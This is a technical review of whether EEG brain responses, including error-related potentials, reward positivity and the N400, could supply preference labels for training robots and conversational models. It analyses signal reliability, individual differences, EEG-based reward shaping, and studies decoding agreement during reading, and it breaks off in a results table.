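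Conversational models can take longer than seven seconds to answer, and some are slower than others. If delay has the same effect outside the laboratory, good answers from a slow model will evoke weaker EEG responses than equally good answers from a fast one. Delaying the faster answer would equalize the wait before reading starts, but readers may still take longer to reach the sentence that shows whether the answer is good if it comes in the fourth paragraph of one answer and the first line of the other.

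Long sessions weaken some responses more than others. In the experiment by Frömer and colleagues, the P3a and the later P300 at the back of the head shrank from block to block, while the early response to feedback did not change significantly. Frömer and colleagues suggest that feedback mattered less to people as they improved. Fatigue would produce a similar decline, and the same two explanations apply to Gao and colleagues' experiment on learning. A task at which people cannot improve would help separate them. For labeling, it may be enough to estimate the decline without explaining it. This could be done with a model like the one in *Using Multilevel Modeling to Examine Blunted Neural Responses to Reward*, which Brush, Ehmann and colleagues used to follow trial-by-trial changes in 100 young adults.

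### Anxiety and depression

Anxious people tend to have larger ERNs. *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* (Moser, Moran and colleagues, 2013) combined 37 studies and found a correlation of −0.25 between anxiety and the ERN. The correlation is negative because a larger ERN is a more negative voltage. It was −0.35 for measures of worry and −0.09 for other measures of anxiety. Such averages probably overestimate the strength of the relationship, because journals are more likely to publish significant results. Saunders and Inzlicht combined 58 results from 3,819 people and found a correlation of −0.19. Several methods of correcting for publication bias reduced it to between −0.05 and −0.18, with an average of −0.12.

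A correlation of −0.12 means that anxiety accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in ERN size between people. Reliably detecting an effect of about this size takes more than 500 participants, according to *Conditions affecting the association of general trait-anxiety with the ERN-Ne*. The link may be real and useful for theories of anxiety, but knowing that a user is anxious barely helps predict the size of that user's ERN.

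The evidence on depression is similar. The meta-analysis *Reward Processing in Depression* combined 12 EEG studies and found that responses to gains and losses differed less in people with depression or at risk of it (d = 0.38). The effect was 0.50 in people under 18 and a nonsignificant 0.26 in adults, but the difference between the age groups was not significant. Results varied across studies far more than chance would explain. Röhlinger and colleagues found no link between the response to gains and losses and current symptoms, past episodes or a family history of depression in 45 participants, whose symptoms ranged from none to severe.

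If the effect size of 0.38 is correct and describes the difference between depressed and healthy people, a randomly chosen depressed person will have a smaller response than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 61% of the time, so a diagnosis of depression is a poor basis for adjusting a person's labels.

In the study of effort and anhedonia (a loss of interest or pleasure), people with anhedonia had voltages 1.57 µV higher overall than the comparison group. Their responses to winning and not winning differed by only 0.83 µV, compared with 1.68 µV in the comparison group. A decoder whose voltage threshold was set using the comparison group would therefore tend to rate people who enjoy things less as more satisfied.

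### Reliable averages, unreliable readings

Psychologists often describe these signals as reliable, meaning that people who have a large average response on one occasion tend to have one on another. Meyer, Bress and Proudfit (2014), for example, found that the ERN remained stable over two years in children and adolescents. Reliability depends on the analysis as well as the brain. *Methodological Choices in Event-Related Potential (ERP) Research*, by Klawohn, Meyer and colleagues, examines how choices such as the reference electrode affect it.

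A label, however, depends on a single reading. The reliability of an average over n trials is

R_n = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_e² / n)

where σ_p² is the variance between people and σ_e² is the variance between trials within a person. In Frömer and colleagues' analysis of the early response to feedback, these were about 9.2 and 27.7. The reliability of an average over 50 trials is then 0.94, which is excellent. Over ten trials it is 0.77, and for a single trial it is 0.25.

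The figure of 0.25 describes how well one reading distinguishes one person from another, but a preference label has to distinguish one answer from another for the same person. That depends on how large the effect of the answer is compared with the noise on a single trial, which has a standard deviation of about 5.3 µV here. If good answers raised the voltage by 1.5 µV relative to bad ones, as gains did relative to losses in Harmon-Jones and colleagues' experiment, a threshold set perfectly for that reader would give the correct label about 56% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the two voltages come from different tasks and different ways of measuring the response. A decoder that combines many electrodes should do better.

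### Two readers and one threshold

Stable differences between people make a shared threshold even worse. In Harmon-Jones and colleagues' experiment, the average voltage was 11.9 µV after gains and 10.4 µV after losses, so the natural threshold is halfway between them, at about 11.2 µV. But the standard deviation between people was about 7 µV, much larger than the 1.5 µV gap between the averages.

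Two readers with identical opinions could produce different voltages. The first might produce 15 µV for a poor answer and 16.5 µV for a good one, while the second produces 5 µV and 6.5 µV, perhaps because of a thicker skull. The decoder would then label every answer the first reader sees "good" and every answer the second reader sees "bad". Even with no noise on single trials, this threshold would be right only about 55% of the time across a population with the averages and spread just given.

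Subtracting each reader's own average solves the problem in this example. If both have seen equal numbers of good and poor answers, their averages are 15.75 and 5.75 µV, and for both of them a good answer is now +0.75 and a poor one −0.75. Some people also respond more strongly than others, so a developer would usually divide by the person's standard deviation too:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the reading, and m and s are that person's average and standard deviation.

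This correction assumes that every reader gets the same mixture of good and bad answers. Suppose the first reader uses a better model and likes every answer. The average is then 16.5 µV, so every answer scores zero apart from noise, and the decoder labels about half of them "bad". Scaling has removed a true difference in satisfaction along with the irrelevant difference in voltage. A developer could instead calculate m and s from a separate session with a known mixture of outcomes, but would have to assume that the reader's voltages do not shift between that session and ordinary use.

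Comparing two answers read by the same person removes the need to know m, because it cancels out, as a shared expectation does. But each reading adds its own noise, so the noise in the difference is about 7.4 µV, √2 times that of a single reading. With a true difference of 1.5 µV, the comparison would correctly identify the better answer about 58% of the time.

### What design and scaling can remove

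Comparing two answers to the same question also removes much of the effect of stakes and of effort spent before reading, but other influences need separate precautions.

| Influence | Precaution | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | Compare answers within one person, or scale each person's readings | Noise on single trials |
| Delay | Show both answers after the same wait | When the reader reaches the decisive sentence |
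| Fatigue | Randomize the order and model the decline | Weaker signals late in a session |
| Effort | Match the answers' length and vocabulary | Effort caused by a confusing explanation |
| Stakes | Compare answers to the same question | An answer that itself reveals a danger |
| Prediction and confidence | Ask readers what they expect before each answer | Expectations that change during reading |
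| Arousal | Match the answers' topic and tone | Emotion caused by what the answer states |

Randomizing the order of the models' replies prevents fatigue from biasing the comparison towards one model, but it cannot restore an EEG response weakened by fatigue. Scaling up a tired reader's small signals also enlarges the noise by the same factor.

The remaining influences come mostly from the answer itself. A developer can equalize how long two readers wait or how tired they are, because both are settled before the answer appears. But the effort of following a muddled explanation, or the alarm at reading about a drug's side effects, varies with the answer that the label is supposed to rate. Matching the answers more closely would leave little to compare, and subtracting an estimate of effort could remove part of the preference, since readers may dislike the muddled explanation because it was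 hard to follow. Effort is also not always a sign of a bad answer, since a correct proof can be harder to read than a plausible wrong one. A decoder that responds to effort would respond the same way to the proof and the muddled explanation.

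## Can machines learn from the brain's response to their mistakes?

Engineers used EEG to train robots and game-playing programs years before they tried it on conversational models. The training relies on error-related potentials (ErrPs), the brain responses people show when a machine makes a mistake. Robots and game-playing programs make short, visible moves towards a goal the observer knows, so judging those moves involves little of the effort and uncertainty of reading.

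Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, analysed ErrPs from 11 people. A target appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. Then either a cursor moved or a small humanoid robot turned its head, towards the target or away from it. Compared with correct moves, wrong ones evoked a more negative voltage at about 200 ms, a more positive one at about 300 ms, and another positive peak near 500 ms. The peak at 300 ms resembles the P300, which is larger for any relevant event that is rare, so surprise may contribute even to this simple ErrP.

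### From error probability to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. Many robot tasks offer a reward only at the end. An arm that moves at random may never put an object in the right place, so it may never get a reward to learn from. Engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. These rewards can come from the brain responses of someone watching, recorded with EEG.

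Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, calculate the total reward as

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the task's own reward, which depends on success and collisions. The variable p is the decoder's estimated probability that the observer saw an error, and α is the weight given to the EEG. If α is 0.3, the reward falls by 0.12 when p is 0.9, rises by 0.09 when p is 0.2, and doesn't change when p is 0.5.

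Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use 1 − p instead, which is never negative. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, this only adds a constant to the total and doesn't change which behavior earns the most. If attempts ended at the moment of success, a robot could earn more by taking longer.

A mediocre decoder can still provide a useful reward. Suppose it outputs only 0 or 1, and detects an error after a share h of wrong moves and a share f of correct ones. The average reward is then higher for a correct move than for a wrong one by α(h − f). For the robot in Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, h was 66% and f was 29%, so the difference would be 37% of the difference with a perfect decoder. An agent that meets the same situation many times can learn from this average, provided the decoder's mistakes are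 random.

### Early experiments with robots and games

In 2017, a team in Bremen trained a simulated robot arm with EEG as the only source of reward. Seven people used hand gestures to tell the arm to move left, right or forward, but the arm's program started with no mapping from gestures to movements. It chose a movement and received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no ErrP and 0 if it found one. The decoder reached 91% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on wrong and correct movements. The arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

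The team then repeated the experiment with a real arm and seven people, two of whom had also taken part in the simulation. Balanced accuracy averaged 90% and ranged from 73% to 98%. In this version, participants chose freely which gesture to make, so the learning program could learn which movement was right only from their brain responses as they watched.

However, before each session, the team gave the program three examples of every gesture with perfect simulated feedback, to avoid a long run of mistakes at the beginning. An untrained arm choosing between three movements would be wrong about two thirds of the time, but the decoder had learned from recordings in which only 11% of movements were wrong. If ErrPs depend on surprise, a machine that usually errs could evoke them with its correct movements, as the predicted response-outcome model implies. Balanced accuracy was still 85% for the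 only person the team tested without these examples, which is some evidence against a complete reversal.

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used ErrPs to control a robot as it chose between two objects. Because there were only two options, knowing that one was wrong was enough to identify the right one. With ten options, nine possibilities would remain, and a model writing a paragraph has far more than ten.

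*Deep reinforcement learning from error-related potentials via an EEG-based brain-computer interface* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2018) defined an "error" as a choice the person did not favor. A machine selected one of two objects at random, and 12 people then selected or adjusted the behavior they wanted. The decoder was right 67% of the time. Its AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action. Training a robot with the decoded signals improved its efficiency by 15%.

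*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used three simple computer games in which an agent had to move a cursor to a target, catch a falling egg or find its way through a maze. Five people watched the agent make a move every 1.5 seconds. The AUC was 0.77 for the cursor game, 0.83 for the egg game and 0.89 for the maze.

Xu and colleagues first gave the agent a penalty whenever the decoder detected an ErrP. This required a brain response to every move in training, or about 2,070 responses per person. To reduce that number, they then had people watch 20 games before training began. They used the decoded responses to derive a reward function that, like a reward model, could score moves nobody had watched. This took about 506 responses per person, 76% fewer, and the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as without EEG.

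The weight of the EEG reward fell during training as 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games played. It started at 3, halved about every 55 games, and was 0.15 after 240. EEG therefore helped the agent early on, but later the agent learned mostly from the ordinary reward for reaching the target. It learned to win faster, which is different from learning what the observer wanted it to do.

Xu and colleagues also argue that EEG gives more accurate labels than button presses. They asked online workers to label each move of a maze agent as right or wrong. At 1.5 seconds per move, after the researchers excluded workers who labeled fewer than half of the moves, the rest correctly labeled 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. But the scoring probably counted missing labels as mistakes, since the two percentages added up to only 78 at 0.5 seconds per move, and random guessing would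 make them add up to 100. The test therefore shows that people can't press buttons fast enough to keep up with a game. That is a good reason to use EEG for games, but someone rating a written answer has as much time as they need.

### Robot arms in 2025

In their pick-and-place experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated arm to carry a can to a marked spot without hitting the objects around it. They compared three kinds of reward. One came only from success and collisions, another added the EEG term, and a third added hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. They repeated the training five times with each of 12 people's decoders. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

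| Stage of training | Task reward only | Task reward and EEG | Task reward and designed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 steps | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Next 50,000 steps | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Last 50,000 steps | 0% | 39% | 54% |

Most of the decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate. The results were best with the largest of the three weights tested for the EEG term (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7). Kim and colleagues describe the arm's performance with EEG as comparable to that with designed points, although with EEG it succeeded 15 percentage points less often in the last stage. Results also varied widely between runs. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, presents the same experiment with the same numbers, so it is not a replication.

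The other 2025 experiment, by Kim and colleagues, trained a simulated seven-joint arm for 250,000 steps and tested the weight more thoroughly.

| Weight of EEG (α) | Success rate | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

With weights from 0.1 to 0.3, the arm's total reward grew faster than without EEG. At 0.4 and above, performance improved early but later levelled off or declined. With a weight of 0.3, the arm learned faster with nearly all 12 people's decoders. The researchers also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the table hardly supports this. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to more collisions than no EEG, and the improvement at 0.3 is negligible compared with the variation between attempts.

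With an EEG weight of 0.5, the arm collided least but also succeeded least. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong EEG feedback made it too cautious. A strong EEG term can easily outweigh the task reward because it applies at every step, while the task reward depends on occasional successes and collisions. At this weight, when p is 0.3, the EEG term adds 0.1 per step. Over the 1,000 steps of an attempt in the pick-and-place experiment, that comes to 100, even if the arm achieves nothing.

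The best weight was 0.7 in one experiment and 0.3 in the other, although the tasks were similar. The researchers could find these values only because they had an independent measure of success. A developer using EEG to train a conversational model would need ordinary ratings to find the best weight.

### Whose brain responses trained the arms?

Both experiments used old recordings instead of having people watch the simulated arms learn. The recordings came from Ehrlich and Cheng's research, in which people had watched a cursor move or a robot turn its head. A program fed these recordings to the decoder while the simulated arm practised. Having people watch the training would have been impractical, since 150,000 steps at 1.5 seconds each would take more than 62 hours.

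Neither paper explains how the program matched the recorded responses to the arm's movements. If it played the recordings in their original order, regardless of what the arm did, the decoded errors could not have indicated which movements were wrong. If it played error responses after bad movements, some other rule must already have identified those movements as bad, and the EEG only added realistic noise to a reward the computer could have calculated without it. A control run with the recordings in random order would show whether the match between responses and movements mattered.

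As an example of an unspoken preference, Kim and colleagues plausibly suggest that people like a robot arm to keep a generous distance from obstacles, even if its path is longer. But the people in the recordings never saw an arm or an obstacle, so their EEG could not reflect this preference. The researchers measured how closely the arm followed a path they had defined in advance. The experiments therefore show how an agent might learn from a noisy error signal, but not that a person's brain responses taught an arm anything about what that person wanted.

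Xu and colleagues' experiment falls between these simulations and the live training in Bremen. In the version that used fewer responses, people watched the game before the agent began learning it. Their 506 responses would take about 13 minutes at 1.5 seconds each, which fits the stated limit of 15 minutes per person and game. The other version's 2,070 responses would take 52 minutes, and the researchers repeated each training run ten times, so people can't have watched all of that training live.

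Live adaptation is possible in simple settings. Ehrlich and Cheng describe a follow-up experiment in which they decoded ErrPs during an interaction and used them to adjust where a robot looked. They suggest that ErrPs could complement other feedback in guiding robots towards human preferences (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018).

### New people and new tasks

A decoder is much more convenient if it works without a long calibration session for each user. Kim and colleagues trained each person's decoder on recordings from the other 11 people. The decoders were 70% to 90% accurate, but a program that always answered "no error" would be about 67% accurate on the full set, because about two thirds of the moves in Ehrlich and Cheng's recordings were correct.

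The colour of the feedback may also have helped the decoder. In Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment, a frame appeared around the target 330 ms after the movement began, green for a correct move and red for a wrong one. The decoder in the pick-and-place experiment used two seconds of EEG, which included the response to the frame. Colour can't explain the whole ErrP, because the clearest difference between correct and wrong moves came at about 260 ms, before the frame appeared, but it could make the later part of the recording easier to classify.

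Transfer between tasks seems harder than transfer between people. *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG* (Völker, 2017) reports 84.1% accuracy when decoders were trained and tested on the same person in a flanker task, and 81.7% when they were tested on someone else. Decoders did not transfer reliably between the flanker task and a task in which people controlled a computer through EEG.

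Ehrlich and Cheng found the same problem with two tasks that differed only in whether a cursor or a robot's head moved. Decoders trained and tested on the same task were 90.6% accurate for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot. Those trained on the cursor and tested on the robot detected only 35% of the robot's errors. Their overall accuracy was still 68.3% because they labeled most moves as correct. When decoders were trained on the robot instead, accuracy on the cursor fell from 90.6% to 73.1%. The researchers advise recalibrating a decoder before using it on a new task.

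Xu and colleagues had more success with their games, which resembled one another. A decoder trained on the egg game had an AUC of 0.81 on the maze, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself. Training on the cursor game gave only 0.69. Applying a decoder calibrated on robots or games to someone reading an answer about tax law would be a much larger change.

A small amount of calibration may help classifiers work on new people. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, using near-infrared light to measure changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. The blood-flow response takes five to seven seconds, so this method cannot record ErrPs. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a simulated robot, a lunar lander and a bird flying between pipes. The researchers trained classifiers to tell good performance from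 bad and measured them by F1, which combines the share of bad performance a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right.

When the training data included other recordings from the same people, the average F1 was 0.67, with chance at 0.50. Classifiers did much worse on new people, but adding about 20% of a new person's data to the training raised the average F1 by a relative 17% for two classes and 41% for three. The paper lists full scores for only one type of classifier. Its two-class average rose from just below chance (0.49) to just above it (0.55), a relative gain of about 13%, and its three-class average rose from 0.29 to 0.41, with chance at 0.33.

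Even this gain may be overstated. Each sample covered five to seven seconds, and a new one started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring samples shared much of their data. If the researchers divided a person's samples at random, some of the test data would have overlapped with the calibration data. They also did not use the classifiers to train an agent, so their results cover only decoding.

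### What makes a machine's error easy to decode

A moving machine gives the decoder a precise starting point. Ehrlich and Cheng timed the start of the cursor's movement with a light sensor on the screen, and the start of the robot's head turn with a light and a sensor. Both the cursor and the head finished moving within 130 ms. Brain responses to the cursor were still much easier to decode, perhaps because its movement was simpler to perceive. A sentence that becomes misleading halfway through is far more complex than either movement.

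Some decoders can detect an error without being told when it began. In one experiment, 15 people steered a robotic arm that stopped unexpectedly on 30% of trials, while a decoder monitored their EEG continuously for ErrPs. But a sudden stop still has a clear onset that everyone notices at about the same time, unlike a flaw in a written argument.

In these tasks, the observer also knows the goal and can judge a move almost immediately, as when the target is on the left and the robot looks to the right. Someone who asks why a program crashed usually doesn't know the answer, so a false explanation may evoke no error response. The person would first have to learn that it was false, perhaps hours later when the suggested repair fails.

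In a maze experiment, Xu and colleagues found that decoders detected 77% of errors in which the agent moved to the wrong square, but 72% of those in which it stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most accurately decoded errors were wrong moves. The researchers suggest that some errors matter more to people than others, but moving to a new square is also more noticeable than staying put, which could explain the result. An assistant that leaves out an important warning also makes an error of omission, and nothing in its reply marks the error for the reader.

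### Detecting an error is not measuring a preference

The labels in most of these experiments came from the task. A move counted as an error if it went away from the target or if a better move was available, and nobody asked observers whether they liked it. In the near-infrared experiment, the label depended on how well the agent was performing, not on the viewer's opinion. High accuracy therefore shows that a decoder can separate two kinds of machine behavior. If observers agree with the task's definition of an error, it also shows that the decoder can often detect when they have seen one.

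Surprise may explain part of the result. In *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, Fava, Villani and Sabattini define ErrPs as responses to an unexpected action by a machine or other agent. Ehrlich and Cheng's machines were wrong on 20% of trials in half of the blocks and on 50% in the other half, but the main analysis combined the two. Comparing them would have shown how much of the response depended on errors being rare. A better test would also include unexpected correct moves, as in the crossed design for separating agreement from surprise.

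Luo and colleagues' experiment offers the best evidence that an ErrP can depend on what a particular person wants. If the machine picked both objects equally often, unwanted choices were no rarer than wanted ones, so rarity alone can't explain why the decoder worked. But once a person has settled on one of two objects as a goal, the other is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that an ErrP can rank two acceptable options or reveal how strongly someone prefers one of them.

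Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their results extend to robot actions that are not clearly right or wrong, or whose correctness depends on the observer's interpretation. A direct test could show people two robot arms that both deliver the can safely, one by a short path and the other with more space around the obstacles. Researchers would ask each person beforehand which path they prefer, and show both equally often. If the decoder's output followed these individual preferences, it would be measuring more than error. A decoder that treated both paths as correct could not help choose between two good answers.

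## Can EEG separate agreement from disagreement while a person reads?

Reading a sentence evokes different EEG responses from watching a robot turn the wrong way. The best-known response to reading is the N400. Several later positive deflections can follow it, including the late positive potential and the P600, which appears about 600 ms after an ungrammatical word and sometimes after one whose meaning doesn't fit. Researchers studying disagreement in readers' EEG have mostly looked for changes in these responses.

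### Predictable words and true statements

Kutas and Hillyard first reported the N400 in 1980, after comparing sentences such as "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" with versions that ended in "dog". Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues recount in *Strong Prediction* that later experiments showed that every word evokes an N400, which is smaller when the word is more predictable. The traditional measure of predictability is cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when asked to complete the sentence. In some experiments, its correlation with the size of the N400 was −0.9 or stronger.

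An unlikely ending evokes about the same N400 whether the sentence strongly suggested a different word or left the ending open, so the N400 does not simply signal a failed prediction. Many researchers conclude that it reflects how much of a word's meaning the context had not already brought to mind.

The size of the N400 can depend little on whether a sentence is true. In a 1984 experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe, "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird" evoked equally small N400s, while "a robin is a vehicle" and "a robin is not a vehicle" both evoked larger ones. A decoder that took a large N400 as a sign of disagreement would wrongly infer that readers agree that a robin is not a bird and disagree that it is not a vehicle. A 2010 experiment did find a smaller N400 at the end of "farmers often grow crops" than at the end of "farmers rarely grow crops", but the difference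 was small.

### What a language model can already compute

Language models offer another measure of predictability. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it after reading the preceding words:

S(w_i) = −log₂ P(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1))

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) reports that surprisal predicts the size of the N400 better than cloze probability, the share of people who guess the word. One weakness of cloze probability is that it is zero for every word nobody guesses, whether the word is reasonable or odd.

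Michaelov and colleagues tested how well surprisal predicts the N400 on single trials from 50 people. Their sentences had four possible endings, as in "On his vacation, he got some much needed" followed by "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". Words like "relaxation" evoked almost the same N400 as words like "rest", although only 2.3% of people had guessed them, compared with 49.8% for the most popular endings. Surprisal from GPT-3 accounted for the N400 better than cloze probability, plausibility ratings or measures of similarity in meaning. It also correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of how implausible the sentences were.

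In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) ran the sentences from eleven earlier experiments through two older language models. A difference in surprisal between two conditions usually, but not always, went with a difference in the N400.

In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) found that larger models and models with more training data predicted the N400 better across nine datasets. These models predicted reading times worse, which is consistent with Oh and Linzen (2026), who argue that recent models predict words so much better than people do that they have become less useful for explaining reading behaviour. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so the N400 trend may not continue in the much larger models that people now use.

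These findings matter for training because a conversational model can compute the surprisal of any text. Adding up the surprisal of every word in answer y to prompt x gives

Σ S(w_i) = −log₂ π(y|x)

An answer's surprisal is the model's own probability for that answer in another form, and the same probability appears in the DPO loss. Suppose a developer labels the answer with the smaller average N400 "chosen". To the extent that the N400 follows the model's surprisal, the chosen answer tends to be the one whose words the model already assigns higher probability, which the developer could have calculated without a reader.

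The N400 overlaps only partly with the model's surprisal, because readers have knowledge that the model lacks. A pharmacist who reads a fluent sentence with the wrong dose in it may show a larger N400 than surprisal predicts, and the excess would be new information. A developer could test for this by subtracting the N400 expected from surprisal and checking whether the remainder still predicts people's judgments. But a false statement will evoke a small N400 and leave no excess if the model assigns it a high probability and the reader has no reason to doubt it.

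### Averaged responses to facts and values

In 2004, a team in Nijmegen tested whether the brain responds differently to false and meaningless statements. Thirty Dutch people read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which Dutch readers know is true. Other versions replaced "yellow" with "white", which makes the sentence false, or "sour", which makes it nonsense. Both replacements evoked a larger N400 than "yellow", and the two effects began and peaked at the same time. The brain therefore uses knowledge of the world as quickly as it uses the meanings of words. But readers also expect the word that completes a well-known fact, so this comparison can't show whether the larger N400 for "white" came from detecting a falsehood or from meeting an unexpected word.

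For moral questions, the later positive responses seem to matter more. Leuthold, Filik and colleagues (2015), in *Online processing of moral transgressions*, recorded EEG while people read short stories without having to judge them. In one story, a character accepts an invitation from a dying grandfather, and in another, an employee accepts one from a married boss who is making advances. Words that made the behaviour unacceptable evoked a larger late positive potential. But a reader can disapprove of the employee's decision without disagreeing with any sentence in the story.

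Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, came closer to measuring disagreement. They compared 21 members of a strict Christian party with 22 non-religious voters for parties with opposing programmes. All were Dutch men, because the Christian party admitted only men at the time. Each read 90 statements on subjects such as euthanasia, abortion and divorce, in versions like "I think euthanasia is an acceptable (or unacceptable) course of action". Because the same word clashed with one group's values and fit the other's, differences between the words could not explain a response that followed each group's values.

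Words that clashed with a reader's values made the voltage 0.50 µV more positive at 200 to 250 ms, 0.50 µV more negative around 400 ms, and 0.46 µV more positive at 500 to 650 ms. Both groups showed this pattern, but for opposite statements. The pattern disappeared when the same words came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", because readers did not yet know what they were judging.

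Van Berkum and colleagues identify the effect at 400 ms as an N400 and suggest three explanations for it. First, readers may expect words that match their values, so the effect would be a form of surprise. Second, the emotional force of a clash may make the brain analyse the word more deeply, so the effect would be a response to salience. Third, a word's meaning to a person may include whether the thing it describes is good or bad. For someone who opposes euthanasia, "acceptable" after "euthanasia" would then fit as badly as "dog" after "coffee with cream and". Only the third explanation comes close to disagreement, and the experiment could not show which is correct. The researchers attribute the late positivity to the extra attention that unpleasant things attract.

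The effects are also very small. With 10 µV of noise on each trial, a threshold on a 0.5 µV difference would classify about 51% of single trials correctly. The main analysis used only strong opinions, leaving out the third of responses that were moderate, missing or at odds with the reader's group. Including the moderate responses shrank the effects to between 0.32 and 0.34 µV.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, kept the critical words the same and changed the sentence before them. "So she sped up the car immediately" is immoral if children have just started crossing the road, nonsensical if the car has no fuel, and unremarkable if the driver is late. Thirty-three people read such passages for comprehension. The immoral versions evoked a late positivity that began at about 300 ms, and from 500 to 900 ms the response to them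 was 1.10 µV more positive than the response to the nonsensical versions.

This positivity varied with moral ratings from a separate group of people, even after controlling for plausibility. It did not vary significantly with the readers' own moral ratings (p = 0.14), though that test was weaker because it used only the immoral passages, which most people rated low. Still, a preference label must reflect the individual reader's opinion, and this evidence supports only a response to what people generally find immoral. The moral ratings also varied with ratings of emotional intensity, so Meng and colleagues cannot separate moral judgment from emotion.

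In the same experiment, surprisal affected the N400 on individual trials, by 0.12 µV per bit, but the average N400 was no larger for immoral or nonsensical passages than for unremarkable ones. Meng and colleagues think the late positivity began early enough to cancel the increase.

### Predicting a yes or a no

Hundrieser, Mattes and Stahl (2021), in *Predicting participants' attitudes from patterns of event-related potentials*, trained decoders on single trials rather than relying on averages alone. Sixty people in Cologne read 90 statements on nine subjects, including war, abortion and nuclear power. Half supported the practice and half opposed it. One second after the last word disappeared, "yes" and "no" appeared on randomly varied sides of the screen, so preparation to move a particular hand cannot explain the result.

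The decoder predicted better than chance whether a reader would respond "yes" or "no", using EEG from two periods after the decisive word, 180 to 260 ms and 470 to 490 ms. Words such as "acceptable" drew a "yes" on some topics and a "no" on others, so identifying the word was not enough to predict the response. This is the best evidence so far that a reader's EEG contains some information about agreement before the reader responds.

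Hundrieser and colleagues tested whether accuracy exceeded chance across the group, which doesn't show how much information the EEG carries. With 58 people in the analysis, an average of a percentage point or two above 50% can be significant. The electrodes that contributed most were on the forehead, directly above the eyes, where voltage was 1.95 µV higher before a "no" than before a "yes". With 10 µV of noise, that difference would give only about 54% accuracy. The difference is also probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured it at the electrodes and in the period where the decoder had already succeeded. Electrodes in this position also pick up eye movements and frowning better than any others. The researchers corrected for blinks but did not test whether eye and muscle signals alone could predict the response.

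A second decoder was trained to predict whether readers were for or against a practice from the moment they saw its name. It succeeded from 170 ms, but this result is much weaker evidence. Each person supported some practices and opposed others, and the same names appeared in training and testing, so the decoder could have learned to recognize "war" or "abortion" without detecting any attitude. Names of supported practices were also 1.6 letters longer on average. Testing the decoder on practices left out of its training, one at a time, would have removed most of this problem.

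Hundrieser and colleagues suggest that both decoders may have detected arousal or pleasantness. People tend to find what they oppose more upsetting than what they support. *Colours' Impact on Morality* cites a similar interpretation of Hundrieser and Stahl's earlier work, that the late positivity was a response to emotionally intense events.

### A test designed for chatbots

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) is the most direct test of whether EEG could provide feedback on text from a conversational model. The researchers selected students who strongly supported social equality, according to four questionnaires, and who reported very good English. Of the 18 participants, they excluded one for not following instructions and four because of noisy eye-tracking data, which they needed for another part of the project, leaving 13.

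In the moral task, participants watched 16 news clips of about a minute each on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. After each clip they read ten statements presented as YouTube comments by strangers. The researchers had written all 160, half to match the participants' values and half to offend them. After a clip about the treatment of women in Iran, for example, one comment called for more independence for women and another for imprisoning those who did not cover their heads.

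The factual task had another 160 statements and no videos. Half were true ("The taste of sugar is sweet") and half false ("A baby cat is called a puppy"). In both tasks, the words appeared one at a time, and only the last word determined whether the statement was acceptable or true. A cross appeared for about half a second before this word, which stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. Participants then had three seconds to press the left arrow for "agree" or "correct", the right arrow for "disagree" or "incorrect", or the down arrow if they were unsure.

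The researchers recorded EEG from 64 electrodes and averaged the voltage at each over twelve 50 ms windows, from 200 to 800 ms after the word appeared, which gave 768 values per trial. For each person, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. They left out trials on which the person's response differed from the intended one, about 11% in the moral task and 6% in the factual task. They then repeated the analysis after removing signals that probably came from outside the brain.

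| Comparison | Accuracy on held-out trials | After removing non-brain signals | People above chance in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words and neutral words | 76% | 74% | 13 of 13 |
| True and false statements | 62% | 59% | 12 of 13 |
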